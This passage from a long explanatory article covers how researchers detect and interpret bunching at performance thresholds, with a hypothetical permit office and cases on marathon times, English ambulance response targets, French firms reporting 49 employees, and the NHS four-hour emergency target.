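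The bounds can be narrow enough to be useful. In *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets*, Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) studied a kink at which self-employed people in Norway clearly bunch. Their bounds were often narrow even under weak assumptions, and the responses were small enough to conclude that the tax wasted little.

Other data can help fill in the hidden stretch. Blomquist and colleagues show in the earlier version that a change in the tax schedule can reveal the elasticity if people's preferences stay the same and some of them face a different rate. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) uses a comparison group to show what shape the distribution would have had without the kink. The researcher then finds the value of D for which the hidden stretch contains as many cases as the spike. For the permit office, the comparison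 group could be applications from a neighbouring town with no limit, but this would help only if that town's committee also met in the fourth week.

### Choices that change the estimate

Even a researcher who wants only the excess mass has to make several decisions, and each can change the answer.

Wider bins smooth out random variation but can hide the cutoff. If the permit office's data came in two-day bins, with days 30 and 31 together, that bin would hold 260 applications against an expected 200. The shortage on day 31 would partly cancel the surplus on day 30, and the measured excess would fall from 200 to 140. Placing a bin edge at the cutoff avoids this.

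The window is harder to choose. If the researcher leaves out only three days on each side of the limit, the excess measured against the flat line is 190 and the missing mass is 150. The fitted curve would also no longer be flat, because the fit would now include the disturbed counts on days 34 to 36. For emergency waits, the researcher similarly has to choose how many minutes to leave out on either side of four hours.

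Early papers chose the window by looking at the graph, according to a World Bank blog post, but researchers can now choose it from the data. Blomquist and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by estimating the elasticity with four windows, using American tax returns from the 1960s at a point where the marginal rate rose from zero to about 16%.

| Window around the kink | Straight line | Polynomial | Lower bound | Upper bound |
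|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±$1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| ±$2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 | 0.385 |
| ±$3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.908 |
| ±$4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 | 1.516 |

The widest window gives a straight-line estimate more than four times that of the narrowest. Judging by eye, Blomquist and colleagues thought the kink might affect incomes more than $2,000 away but not those more than $4,000 away. Across that range, the estimate runs from 0.157 to 0.390. This is a hard case because the number of taxpayers was rising steeply around the kink. Where the distribution is flatter, widening the window should distort the estimate less.

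*Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* (2025) checks the window more formally, by modeling the data as a mixture of ordinary cases and cases that bunch. For a cutoff at 50,000, the window ran from 40,000 to 60,000, and the estimated distribution of bunching cases fell to almost nothing at both ends. This suggests the window was wide enough, if the model separates the two kinds of cases correctly.

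Another approach is to widen the window until missing mass equals excess mass. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of Colombian public procurement, tried this for contracts valued just below the limits at which stricter purchasing rules apply. At the limit for small purchases, the two masses still didn't match when the window reached 25% above the limit, the maximum the study allowed, possibly because officials split large contracts into several small ones. Splitting would add contracts below the limit without removing as many from just above it. A researcher who forced the masses to match would miss this, and could no longer use the match to check the curve.

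The order of the curve can matter just as much. Suppose the four bins on each side of the permit office's window hold 102, 99, 96 and 92 applications, going outwards. A straight line fitted to them is flat at about 97 and gives an excess of 217 and a missing mass of 184. A curve of order 2 rises to about 111 in the middle, which cuts the excess to 150 and raises the missing mass to 250. The curve fits the outer bins much better, but the straight line comes closer to balancing the two masses. Neither a better fit nor a closer balance is enough to establish what the counts between days 25 and 36 would have been without the target.

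The Colombian study chose an order between 2 and 10 by repeatedly leaving out one bin and checking how well the curve predicted it, which led to orders of 9 and 10. The estimated bunching changed by less than a fifth across orders from 3 to 10 and across different windows. But a good prediction outside the window is not evidence about the inside, as Huang (2026) also warns in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*. Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, makes explicit the necessary assumption that the counterfactual is analytic, which means so smooth that its shape on one stretch determines its shape everywhere else. The permit office's committee could easily violate this assumption.

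When people can't control their results precisely, the excess spreads over more bins, so the window has to be wider and the curve has to cover a wider range without data. Imprecise control can also leave people who aimed to pass on the failing side, which hides part of the missing mass. Bertanha and colleagues give an example in which the polynomial method fails to recover the distribution that would exist without such errors. Goff's bounds allow for blurred bunching, but they become wider and apply to everyone who intended to bunch, a group that nobody can identify exactly.

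Repeated observations cause a different problem. Marx notes that a worker who turns down a raise to stay below a limit will probably earn less the next year too, so the limit can distort incomes far from it. If the limit stays in place, workers may gather below it year after year until few remain above, and the bins outside the window no longer show what would have happened without it. Marx therefore follows each worker or organisation and compares growth rates. Two groups that start at different incomes need different growth rates to reach the limit, so each group can be used to estimate how often the other would have grown by that amount without the limit. The method also showed that some charities near the reporting limit had probably filed late or not at all, which removes cases from the graph instead of moving them. The same concern applies to companies that report earnings every quarter,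 where scaling and sample selection can also distort the graph.

Small numbers make all of these problems worse. In Huang's simulations of a kink, when a sample contained two bunching cases on average, conventional 95% confidence intervals included the true elasticity only about 86% of the time. With an average of 0.2 cases, they did so less than 20% of the time, mainly because a sample with no bunching produces an estimate of zero with no apparent uncertainty. Huang shows that the best achievable error in the elasticity is roughly proportional to

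√((γ + d) / (nd²)) + d^s

where n is the number of cases, d is the size of the kink, γ is the share of cases that would sit exactly at the cutoff anyway, and s measures the smoothness of the counterfactual. More data shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. A larger kink attracts more people, which reduces the first term, but it also widens the hidden stretch and increases the second.

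The share γ is often large because people like round numbers. *Coarse Wage-Setting and Behavioral Firms* (2022) finds a spike in the pay of newly hired Brazilian workers at exactly 3,000 reais, with a matching shortage at nearby wages. Employers' preference for round figures can explain this without any target. In one of Huang's simulations, about 507 of 5,000 cases sat at the cutoff, which alone would look like strong evidence of gaming, but only seven were there because of the incentive.

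If a cutoff is a round number, a single graph cannot show whether a spike beside it comes from gaming or rounding. Colombia's procurement limits make it possible to separate the two because they differ between five groups of public bodies, according to budget size, and change every January. Spikes that officials create to avoid the stricter rules should move with the limits, while spikes from rounding should stay at multiples of a million pesos, which account for 28% of the contracts.

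## Checking for causes other than gaming

Rounding is only one explanation to consider before calling a spike gaming. The permit office decided about 200 more applications than expected just within its 30-day limit. At least seven causes, alone or together, could produce such a spike.

| Cause | How it could happen in the permit office | Trace it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Real extra effort | Staff work overtime on applications close to day 30 | Independent records confirm the dates, and overtime rises near the limit |
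| False recording | Staff write "day 30" on letters that they post on day 32 | The postmarks have no spike |
| Choosing which cases to count | Staff reclassify late applications as "complex", which exempts them | Applications disappear after day 30 and the number of exemptions rises |
| Moving the target | The council extends the limit for applications that are running late | Decisions gather beside the final limit but not the original one |
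| Personal goals | Staff take pride in finishing within a month | Offices that earn no fee have a spike too |
| Rounding | Staff enter "30 days" for anything close to a month | Spikes recur at round numbers, with shortages on both sides of each |
| The way a sample was built | The council publishes late decisions only if someone appeals | The jump disappears in the complete files |

Staff who choose which cases to count can create a jump at the cutoff without adding any cases to the passing side. Suppose the target is 30 days, 100 applications would finish on each day, and staff exempt 60 of those that would finish on day 31. The counts for days 30 and 31 are then 100 and 40. A density test would find a large jump, even though day 30 has no excess mass. The lack of excess is harder to notice in percentages, because removing cases from day 31 raises every other day's share of the total.

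A target can also move towards the results. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that ambulances in Wales kept missing the target of reaching 75% of calls within eight minutes, so officials cut the required share to 65% in April 2004 and to 60% in April 2005. The Welsh service missed those targets too. If it had met them, a graph of results measured from the current target would have shown success even if no ambulance had arrived sooner. Company earnings can similarly gather at forecasts if analysts lower their forecasts to figures that companies can beat.

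Sampling can hide a spike. Since August 2016, French companies that declare fewer than 50 employees have been able to keep their accounts confidential, according to a policy brief by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. A researcher who counted only public accounts could find too few companies just below 50, even if no company had changed its size or its records.

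### Five checks

The simplest check is to look for spikes at values that carry no reward. Day 30 has 120 more applications than expected. If days 20 and 40, which don't affect any fee, each had a surplus of 60, habit could plausibly explain about half the surplus on day 30. It might explain more, since 30 days is roughly a month and may be a more natural goal. This check cannot show what caused the rest.

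Better evidence comes from a change in the cutoff, as with Colombia's procurement limits. If the permit office's limit moved from 30 to 37 days and the spike moved with it, rounding and personal goals would both be unlikely explanations. A spike that stayed at day 30 would suggest habit, although staff might not have heard about the change. A shift in the spike would not show whether staff hurried their decisions or wrote false dates.

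An independent measure can separate those two possibilities. A researcher could use postmarks for the permit office and a second test with no stakes for schools. The independent measure has to cover the same thing as the original and be accurate. If each postmark were equally likely to be off by any number of days from three early to three late, the 120 extra applications on day 30 would be spread over seven days, at about 17 a day. The spike would nearly vanish from the postmark data even if every date in the office's own files were correct.

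Researchers can also compare characteristics that nobody could have altered, such as the size of the building in each application or the age of each emergency patient. Large buildings probably take longer to assess, so their share of applications should rise gradually with the number of days taken. If that share suddenly doubles after day 30, staff have probably been choosing which applications to hurry, exempt or misdate. A smooth trend doesn't rule out gaming, because a clerk who alters dates at random would leave the mix of buildings unchanged.

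The last check is to look for matching jumps in other outcomes. If staff rush decisions to meet the limit, applicants might successfully appeal more of the decisions from days 29 and 30. If staff only alter dates, there is no reason to expect more mistakes. A jump can also have other causes, such as a different mix of cases or a rule that depends on the recorded date. For example, if the office refunds everyone whose file says "day 31" or later, refunds will jump at the limit even if half the dates are false.

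### Marathon runners and round numbers

Marathon times show how much bunching personal goals can produce when there is no institution to deceive. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Allen, Dechow and colleagues, 2014) has a sample of 9,524,071 finishing times from 1970 to 2013, mostly from American races since 2000. The published version has 9,789,093.

In the 2014 version, 51.4% more runners finished in the last minute before three hours than in the first minute after it. The difference was 29.6% at four hours, 21.7% at three and a half hours, and 8.6% at three hours and 20 minutes. In the last four minutes before three hours, 24.6% more runners finished than a fitted curve predicted. In the last four minutes before four hours, 47,363 more runners finished than predicted.

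Few of these runners had anything material to gain. At the 2013 Chicago Marathon, the slowest prize winner came 721st out of 39,122. A fast time can also qualify a runner for the Boston Marathon, and the qualifying times are round numbers. But three hours has not been one of them since 1989, and the spike there has persisted. Because qualifying times depend on age and sex, Allen and colleagues could also leave out the runners for whom a given round number was a qualifying time. This reduced the excess before 3:10 from 7.2% to 5.0% and changed the other estimates less.

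Official pacesetters, who run at the speed needed for a particular finishing time, could also cause the spikes. But the spikes were still there in 3,268 races with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had no pacesetters.

False recording is unlikely because many races time runners with a radio chip on the shoe or bib. The chip also makes it possible to compare a runner's own time with the race clock. The two differ in a large race because a runner may cross the starting line many minutes after the official start. Among runners whose two times differed by at least two minutes, the excess just before four hours was 12.6% in their own times, which are the times runners watch, and 1.0% on the race clock.

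The runners really did put in extra effort. About 25% normally sped up over the last 2.195 kilometres, but around 35% did so if they were on course to finish right at a round number. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that some may have wanted to impress other people, so pride may not be the whole explanation.

Four hours is also a round number, so some of the spike in English emergency departments could come from staff who would want to finish within that time even if nobody penalised them for taking longer. The size of the marathon effect is a poor guide to how much of the spike this explains, since runners choose their own goals and train for months to reach them.

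### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

All four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the eight-minute ambulance target, but only England made it part of "star ratings". These were published scores from zero to three stars, and a chief executive could lose their job over a zero. In England, 3 of 32 services reported meeting the target in 2000-01, rising to 26 of 31 in 2004-05. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland each reached less than 60% of life-threatening calls in time. The ratings did not reward reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, and English services hardly improved at this.

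This comparison strongly suggests that the ratings changed reported performance. It cannot show how much faster ambulances arrived, because the figures came from the services' own records.

The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, examined the distribution of response times at every English ambulance service. Bevan and Hamblin reproduce six examples. One has no obvious break. Four others have a slight step, a steeper slope, a bulge or a large spike around eight minutes, each a sign of altered times. The sixth has a spike at every minute because staff had entered many of the times by hand, to the nearest minute. Someone who looked only at the eight-minute spike might have mistaken this poor record-keeping for cheating.

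Where there was a clear break, the inspectors fitted a line to the responses between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict how many should have taken between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number fell outside the 95% prediction interval. But staff had apparently moved calls into the minute used to fit the line, so the prediction was probably too high, which would exaggerate the shortage after 8:00.

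The inspectors estimated that altering times improved a service's result by at most 6%, while reported performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that star ratings produced substantial improvements. This is reasonable if altered times were the main form of gaming, but later audits found other forms.

In 2006, after staff at one service contacted the health service's fraud investigators, an audit found that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately. Some started the clock late, some used unsynchronised clocks, and some changed a call's urgency after the ambulance had arrived, to suit the response time. A 2007 audit of the former Wiltshire service found that control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had named the same service as one of the worst offenders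 up to three years earlier.

Some of these practices leave no spike. Starting every clock 30 seconds late shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape. Downgrading a call after a late arrival removes a failure but adds nothing just below eight minutes. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening varied fivefold between services, so they had ample scope to downgrade calls. Staff at many services alleged that this happened, but the inspectors found hard evidence only once. Bevan and Hamblin consider the loose definitions more troubling than the altered times.

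They recommend also recording how often patients' hearts start beating again after a cardiac arrest. They cite a Scottish study by Pell and colleagues, in which only 6% of cardiac arrest patients survived to leave hospital. Pell and colleagues estimated that 8% to 10% would have survived if ambulances had reached them within eight or five minutes. Faster responses should therefore save a few more patients in every hundred, which altering the recorded times would not do.

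### French companies with 49 employees

A French company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, share profits with its staff and meet several other obligations. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2013), Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen counted 416 manufacturing companies with exactly 49 employees and only 160 with 50. They concluded that many companies stay small to avoid the rules. In a 2016 version of the paper, they estimated the cost to France at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

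Garicano and colleagues took their headcounts from tax returns, on which companies declare their own size. They noticed that the jump was weaker in social security records. They suggested that other sources contained more measurement error, and that a count of full-time equivalents showed a smaller jump because most of the rules used headcounts.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) used the same kinds of records but reached a very different conclusion in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. Employers must report every employee's pay and dates of employment to social security, and errors can lead to heavy fines. When Askenazy and colleagues used these reports to rebuild the exact figure required on the tax return, the average of the headcounts at the end of each quarter, the spike at 49 disappeared.

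This alone does not prove that companies lied. Only 10 to 20% of companies declared the same number as the rebuilt count, so errors in the social security data might have blurred a real spike. Askenazy and colleagues therefore examined how the two numbers differed. The share of companies declaring fewer employees than the rebuilt count rose from about 50% to 70% around the cutoff. Understating by exactly one employee suddenly became more common at a rebuilt count of 50, understating by two at 51, and so on, in each case the amount needed to declare 49. The pattern was still visible among companies more than 20 employees over the cutoff.

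Askenazy and colleagues found a surplus of companies that declared 49 employees on their tax returns but had 50 by the rebuilt count, and no similar surplus of companies that declared 49 but had 48. If the returns were correct and many companies really had 49 employees, random errors in the rebuilt count would have given some of them 50 and others 48, producing both surpluses. Deliberate under-reporting is therefore a much better explanation than random error.

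Under-reporting carries little risk. The headcount on the tax return generally doesn't affect a company's tax, and labour inspectors don't use it. The law bases the works council and profit-sharing rules on full-time equivalents, which outsiders cannot calculate. The declared headcount is often the only public figure, so a union looking for companies without a works council has to rely on it. The share of companies that had a works council or had tried to elect one jumped from about 25% to 60% at 50 declared employees, but it did not jump at 50 full-time equivalents in the rebuilt data.

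Profits per employee also fell at the declared cutoff, from about €6,400 among companies declaring 40 to 49 employees to about €5,300 among those declaring 50 or more. The direct costs of works councils and profit-sharing explain most of the difference. A company that declares 50 employees is more likely to bear these costs whatever its true size, so a researcher who had only the tax returns could not take the drop as confirmation that the headcounts were real.

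There is evidence that some companies really do hold back. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen report that the share of innovating companies falls sharply just below the cutoff, and that companies there respond less to growth in their export markets. Under-reporting does not easily explain this. A company with 55 employees that declares 49 has already grown past the cutoff, so it has no obvious reason to avoid innovation. Mixing such companies with those that really have 49 employees should make the fall smaller, unless companies that under-report were less innovative to begin with.

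Askenazy and colleagues found that, in the rebuilt data, companies declaring 49 employees later grew as much as those declaring slightly more. Among companies that had 50 to 54 employees by the researchers' count, those that declared fewer than 50 had grown much faster in earlier years than those that declared 50 or more, so comparing their later growth cannot isolate the effect of under-reporting. The evidence suggests that the 3.4% estimate is too high, because it counts companies that hid their growth as companies that stopped growing, though Askenazy and colleagues do not claim that the rules cost nothing.

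In 2008, France's statistics office started replacing the declared headcounts in its research files, mostly with figures from social security, and the spike shrank. Someone comparing the 2007 and 2008 files without knowing this might have concluded that companies had stopped avoiding the rules.

### From a spike to a claim

A researcher who finds a spike can work through the following steps and stop where the evidence runs out.

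1. Redraw the graph with every case, including exempt ones, and measure each case against the original target. If the spike disappears, claim only that the choice of cases or a change in the target produced it. This is gaming if the institution made that choice to improve its result.
2. Compare the spike with those at similar values that carry no reward. If it is no larger, rounding or personal goals are enough to explain it.
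3. Check whether the spike moves with the cutoff, or is missing where the same cutoff carries no reward. If so, claim that the reward schedule caused a distortion. If neither comparison is possible, say that the spike is consistent with a distortion.
4. Compare the records with an independent measure. If the gap between the two widens suddenly at the cutoff, in the direction that earns the reward, claim false recording. If the independent measure has the same spike, claim that behaviour really changed. Without such a measure, leave open which of the two happened.
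5. Where behaviour changed, check that the cases on either side of the cutoff are similar in characteristics that nobody could alter, then look at the outcomes that the measure stands for. If those improved as much as the measured result implies, claim real improvement. If they did not, and the data were good enough to detect the improvement, claim gaming.

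## Worked case: four-hour emergency waits in England

The four-hour spike is a good case for these steps because English records link each emergency patient's wait to the treatment that followed and to the date of any later death. Researchers can therefore count the patients in the spike and also study what happened to them.

Hospitals had strong reasons to respond to the target. While the 98% rule was coming into force in 2004 and 2005, they could earn money for investment by meeting it early. Under the later 95% rule they faced fines, as well as the threat to managers' jobs. Gruber and colleagues cite an estimate that hospitals paid $325 million in 2015 for missing this and other targets, about a third of their deficits. Managers reorganised departments around the four-hour limit. Software tracked every patient's wait and changed the colour of the screen as the patient neared the limit,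 and most departments employed someone to tell doctors when a decision was due.

No major emergency department now gets 95% of patients out within four hours over a full year. According to the National Audit Office, the best managed 92% in 2025-26 and the worst 44%. NHS England has set lower targets since 2023: 76% for March 2024, 78% for March 2025 and March 2026, and an average of 85% for 2028-29. The national figure was 74.9% for 2025-26 and 77.1% for March 2026, almost a point below that month's target.

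The national figure combines major emergency departments with centres that treat sprains and other minor problems. In 2025-26, major departments got 60.9% of patients out within four hours, compared with about 97% at the minor injury centres. A trust can therefore improve its percentage by taking over a minor injury centre. If 10,000 patients a month attend its major department and 60% leave in time, adding a centre with 5,000 patients and a 97% record raises the trust to 72%, even though no patient leaves sooner. Henderson and Boyle (2021), then leaders of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, describe such takeovers in *The clinically led review of NHS access standards in England* as something "we have all seen". A takeover adds mostly short stays to the graph of waits, so it would not create a spike at four hours.

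### Who moved and what changed

Gruber and colleagues studied 24.7 million visits to 184 major departments between April 2011 and March 2013, when most hospitals were close to the 95% target. They counted visits in ten-minute bins and estimated the waits without the target by the method described earlier, using a tenth-order polynomial. They set the start of the window at 180 minutes by eye, then moved the end outwards until the surplus of patients before four hours equalled the shortage afterwards, which happened at 400 minutes.

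The target cut the average wait by 7 minutes across all patients and by 21 minutes among those in the window. Patients whose waits it brought under four hours left an average of 59 minutes sooner. If they account for the whole reduction, they made up about one visit in eight, or roughly three million over the two years. Gruber and colleagues estimated the reduction in the window at 19 minutes in their 2018 working paper and revised it to 21 in the published version.

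Finding out whether the target changed patients' care was harder. Hospitals admitted an unusually large share of the patients who left the emergency department just before four hours, which could have happened in two ways. Patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours tend to be sicker, and many would have needed a bed whenever they left. Moving them into the hour before the cutoff raises the admission rate for that hour even if no one's care changes. Gruber and colleagues call this the composition effect. The distortion effect is a change in a patient's care caused by the target, such as admitting someone who would otherwise have gone home.

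To separate the two, they calculated the admission rate that the composition effect would produce by itself:

expected rate = ρ × A + (1 − ρ) × B

ρ is the share of patients in the hour before the cutoff who would have left in that hour anyway. A is the admission rate those patients would have had without the target, and B is the rate for patients who would have left after four hours. Researchers can estimate all three from the fitted curves.

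Suppose that of every 100 patients who left in that hour, 60 would have left then anyway and 40 left sooner because of the target. If 30% of the first group and 50% of the second needed a bed, the expected number of admissions is 38, with 18 from the first group and 20 from the second. If hospitals admitted 43, the distortion effect is five extra admissions.

The real figures were similar. The composition effect would have produced an admission rate of 37.9%, but hospitals admitted about 42.5% of patients. The table gives the main estimates for the hour before the cutoff, from the 2019 version of the paper.

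| Outcome | Expected from composition alone | Distortion effect | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted to a ward | 37.9% | +4.6 points | +12.2% |
| Sent home | 47.2% | −3.3 points | −7.0% |
| Referred elsewhere | 15.0% | −1.3 points | −8.9% |
| Tests per patient | 2.37 | +0.11 | +4.6% |
| Days in hospital | 2.30 | None detected | |
| Procedures on the ward | 0.29 | None detected | |
| Cost within 30 days | $2,607 | +$129 | +4.9% |
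| Died within 30 days | 2.9% | −0.4 points | −13.8% |
| Died within 90 days | 4.8% | −0.4 points | −7.9% |
| Died within a year | 9.0% | −0.3 points | −3.1% |

The extra tests suggest that doctors ordered a scan or a blood test to reach a decision when they might otherwise have watched the patient for longer. The placeholder admissions led to no detectable increase in days in hospital or procedures. The government still paid hospitals for these admissions, and the payments make up nearly all of the extra $129.

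Dividing that $129 by the 0.3-percentage-point fall in deaths within a year gives a cost of $43,000 for each year of life saved, if every survivor gains exactly one year. This is just above the British benchmark of $28,000 to $42,000 given by Gruber and colleagues, but the $129 is what the government paid, and placeholder admissions probably cost hospitals much less to provide. The estimate is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the one-year effect runs from a fall of about 6% to no fall at all. The 30-day fall in deaths is far more certain, with an interval from about 10% to 18%.

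### Placeholders and lives saved

These estimates imply 46 extra admissions and four fewer deaths within a month for every 1,000 patients who left in the hour before the cutoff. The extra admissions could explain the fewer deaths, since ward staff may catch problems that a busy emergency department misses. Gruber and colleagues tested this explanation by looking for groups of patients in which the target had changed waits but not admissions, or admissions but not waits.

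Gruber and colleagues first compared 36 diagnoses. The target shortened waits most for the most serious ones, because those patients were the most likely to reach four hours, but it did not raise their admissions more than other patients'. Deaths also fell most among these patients. The researchers then compared days when wards were quiet with days when they were full. On full days hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but waits and deaths both fell about as much as on quiet days. The fall in deaths therefore tracked the time saved and had little to do with the extra admissions. Diagnoses differ in many other ways, so the researchers call this highly suggestive, not proof.

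About 48% of the time saved came from starting treatment sooner, 45% from finishing it sooner and the rest from a quicker first assessment. Death rates fell most among patients with sepsis and those with strokes or other blood vessel problems, for whom medical studies have found that delay is dangerous. Patients with breathing problems accounted for about a third of the lives saved because there are so many of them. Deaths from cancer, where an hour in the emergency department should make little difference, did not change significantly.

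Doctors cannot always tell when a patient arrives whether the illness is serious. A crude target that makes them hurry everyone also makes them hurry the patients they have misjudged, which would explain why it could work better than letting doctors set their own priorities.

A single spike can therefore contain both kinds of case, such as a patient with mild chest pain who spends a night on a ward for no medical reason and one with an unrecognised stroke who reaches a scanner an hour earlier. Some patients may belong to both groups. The records also did not show where patients physically were, so some of the placeholder admissions may have existed only on paper, like those to New Zealand's nominal short-stay units.

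The benefit probably also depends on where the cutoff lies. A cutoff leads hospitals to focus on patients near it, and patients who stay for around four hours are sicker than average. A one-hour limit with the same fines might have led hospitals to focus on patients with minor injuries, such as sprained ankles.

### Other explanations for the results

Gruber and colleagues show that waits at a large Californian hospital have no spike at four hours. This suggests that, without a target, staff don't aim for four hours just because it is a round number, though one hospital in a different health system is weak evidence.

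Staff could also have created the spike by recording false times. People who invent figures tend to favour certain final digits, and Gruber and colleagues used the digits in these records to estimate that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of them. They also point out that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011-12. An average department saw a little over 200 patients a day, so four or five false records a day would have been enough for such a hospital to meet the target. Admissions, costs and deaths also change abruptly at four hours.

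The digit test is not decisive, because it would miss changes that keep the final digit the same, such as from 247 minutes to 237. The abrupt changes in admissions and deaths are not decisive either, because moving a sick patient's record across the cutoff also moves that patient's admission and risk of death. The distortion effects are better evidence, since they remain after adjusting for who moved. False times could produce them only if staff's choice of which records to alter was related to the outcome. The near misses are also persuasive, at least against the idea that hospitals could falsify records freely.

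A more serious worry is that the adjustment assumes the patients whom hospitals hurried resembled those who still stayed past four hours. Some patients stay late because they are too unstable to move. If hospitals hurried the stable ones, who were less likely to die anyway, their lower death rate would look like an effect of the target.

Gruber and colleagues checked this by applying the same calculation to characteristics that hospitals could not change. The patients' average age and the share who had come by ambulance were close to what the assumption predicts. The share of men was 0.5 percentage points too low, but they consider this test unreliable because the curve fits the data on sex poorly. The patients whom hospitals hurried had slightly worse medical histories, with a score for past illness 4% higher than expected. This difference would make the fall in deaths look smaller than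 it was, rather than larger.

When the researchers combined these characteristics into a predicted risk of death, they found no significant difference. But the prediction explains only 6% of the variation in deaths, so doctors may have chosen patients by signs missing from the records. The cancer result is evidence against this, because cancer deaths should also have appeared to fall if doctors were hurrying generally healthier patients. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose, since in a typical hour a hospital had three or four patients approaching the limit and about as many doctors on shift.

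The method also assumes that the target did not change waits outside the window. But a doctor who rushes to finish with one patient at three hours 50 minutes may keep another waiting. Gruber and colleagues found that new arrivals likely to stay for three to four hours waited longer when many of the people ahead of them were close to the limit. They found no such increase among those likely to leave within three hours. Hospitals also ranked serious and minor cases in the same way in busy and quiet periods. These checks cannot rule out a permanent change in priorities that affects all periods alike, because no systematic records of waits exist from before the target.

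Even if every assumption holds, the estimates describe only the short-term effect of removing the four-hour limit, with the same staff, software and funding. They leave out the effects of any doctors hospitals hired or systems they bought because of the target. The target's total effect since 2004 could be considerably larger or smaller.

The estimates may not apply to today's hospitals either. The IFS judged that the target worked well for patients "at least when hospitals are broadly meeting the standard". In 2025-26, about four in ten patients at major departments stayed longer than four hours. Many of them would probably have stayed so far past the limit that getting them out in time would have taken more effort than it was worth to the hospital.

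### Fourteen trusts without the four-hour target

NHS England was more critical of the target than the economists were. Its *Clinically-led Review of NHS Access Standards* (2019) found that 18% of all emergency admissions in 2018 came in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. It calculated that the target directly shortened waits for only about 10% of patients, close to the one in eight implied by Gruber and colleagues' estimates.

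The review proposed judging hospitals partly on their mean wait, which has no threshold. In a department with 100 patients, cutting one wait from 16 hours to five lowers the mean by 6.6 minutes but leaves the percentage of patients who wait under four hours unchanged. Cutting one wait from four hours five minutes to three hours 55 minutes raises that percentage by one point but lowers the mean by only six seconds.

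A mean gives a minute saved on a sprained ankle the same weight as a minute saved on a stroke, so the review also proposed time limits for treating strokes, heart attacks and a few other emergencies. The IFS objected that these limits would do little for seriously ill but undiagnosed patients, who seem to have benefited from the four-hour target. It added that hospitals might manipulate the diagnoses they recorded.

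Fourteen trusts tried out the new measures from May 2019 to May 2023. According to NHS England (2023), officials agreed to monitor the trusts on these measures instead of the four-hour standard. NHS England's *Urgent and Emergency Care (UEC)* lists the trusts, which range from large London ones such as Imperial College to smaller ones such as Rotherham. The trial provided a group of English hospitals free of pressure to meet the cutoff, which Gruber and colleagues had lacked.

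Early results from the test sites were encouraging. NHS England's *Measuring what matters* (2019) reported that the number of patients staying more than 12 hours had fallen faster there than in a control group. *Clinical Review of Standards* (Powis, 2020), a paper by NHS England's national medical director for its board, reported that by January 2020 these long stays were increasing, but more slowly than elsewhere. The surge of admissions just before four hours had shrunk. The share of patients admitted was also falling faster than at other trusts, and some patients were staying slightly longer so that they could go home instead of to a ward.

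This is what one would expect if the target had caused both the spike and the placeholder admissions. Rounding and personal goals are poor explanations, since staff at the 14 trusts could still see the clock. But Powis gave no figures for the size of these changes, and neither did NHS England's *Transformation of urgent and emergency care* (2020), which recommended dropping the four-hour standard. We therefore cannot check whether admissions fell by close to the 4.6 points that Gruber and colleagues' estimate implies.

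Others were less impressed. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2019) thought it was too early for strong conclusions and wanted to know how a small rise in the mean wait had affected crowding. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, said it was unclear which patients had gained or lost, and that many had so far waited longer. Henderson and Boyle later called the findings "of limited value" beyond showing that the change had not led to catastrophe. They accepted that the spike had shrunk and short admissions had declined, but said crowding had worsened.

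Henderson and Boyle blamed the crowding on the loss of oversight, because trusts in the trial no longer had to report their performance in the usual way. But the trial had changed both what officials measured and how closely they watched, and either change might have caused the crowding and part of the fall in last-minute admissions. In its response to the proposals, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2021) similarly feared that trusts "may take their foot off the gas" without clear scrutiny.

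The trial is also a poor guide to how a smooth reward would work, because NHS England had not yet decided what mean wait would count as good enough. A fair comparison would have tied as much money and as many jobs to the mean wait as to the four-hour limit. The trusts had agreed to take part, which may make them unusual, and the pandemic disrupted every hospital less than a year into the trial. The government kept its public pledge of a four-hour maximum throughout, which may be one reason the spike shrank but did not disappear.

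The 2020 proposals would have brought cutoffs back in another form. NHS England suggested ten measures, with one point for passing each and none for failing. A trust would have earned a point if its mean wait was just below some threshold, but not if it was just above. Trusts would therefore have had a reason to bring their means just under the threshold, but not to bunch individual waits at any particular time, since cutting a minute from any patient's wait lowers the mean by the same amount.

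Henderson and Boyle also worried that 12 hours would become "the new four hours". In 2025 NHS England set a limit of 10% on the share of patients staying that long. The National Audit Office reports that the NHS met the limit in 2025-26, when the share was about 10%. The national percentage cannot show whether stays bunch around 12 hours, but a graph of individual stays could.

NHS England also tested a mean wait for planned treatment, at twelve trusts, in place of the target to start treatment within 18 weeks of referral. Under that target, a hospital that cares only about meeting it gains more by treating someone who has waited 17 weeks than someone who has already waited more than 18. Powis reported that using the mean avoided such perverse incentives and encouraged hospitals to treat patients in order after urgent cases, though it was too early to know whether long waits would fall.

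The four-hour standard survived, but the trial left gaps in the national statistics that can mislead readers. The National Audit Office's text gives performance of 70.8% for 2022-23, but the annual figures in its chart show 63%. The chart probably counts patients at the 14 trial trusts among all visits but not among those who left within four hours. To account for the difference, those trusts would need to have had about 11% of all visits, which is plausible because they were 14 of roughly 120 trusts with major departments. The missing data therefore exaggerates both the slump the chart shows when the trial began and the recovery when it ended.

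### The push in March

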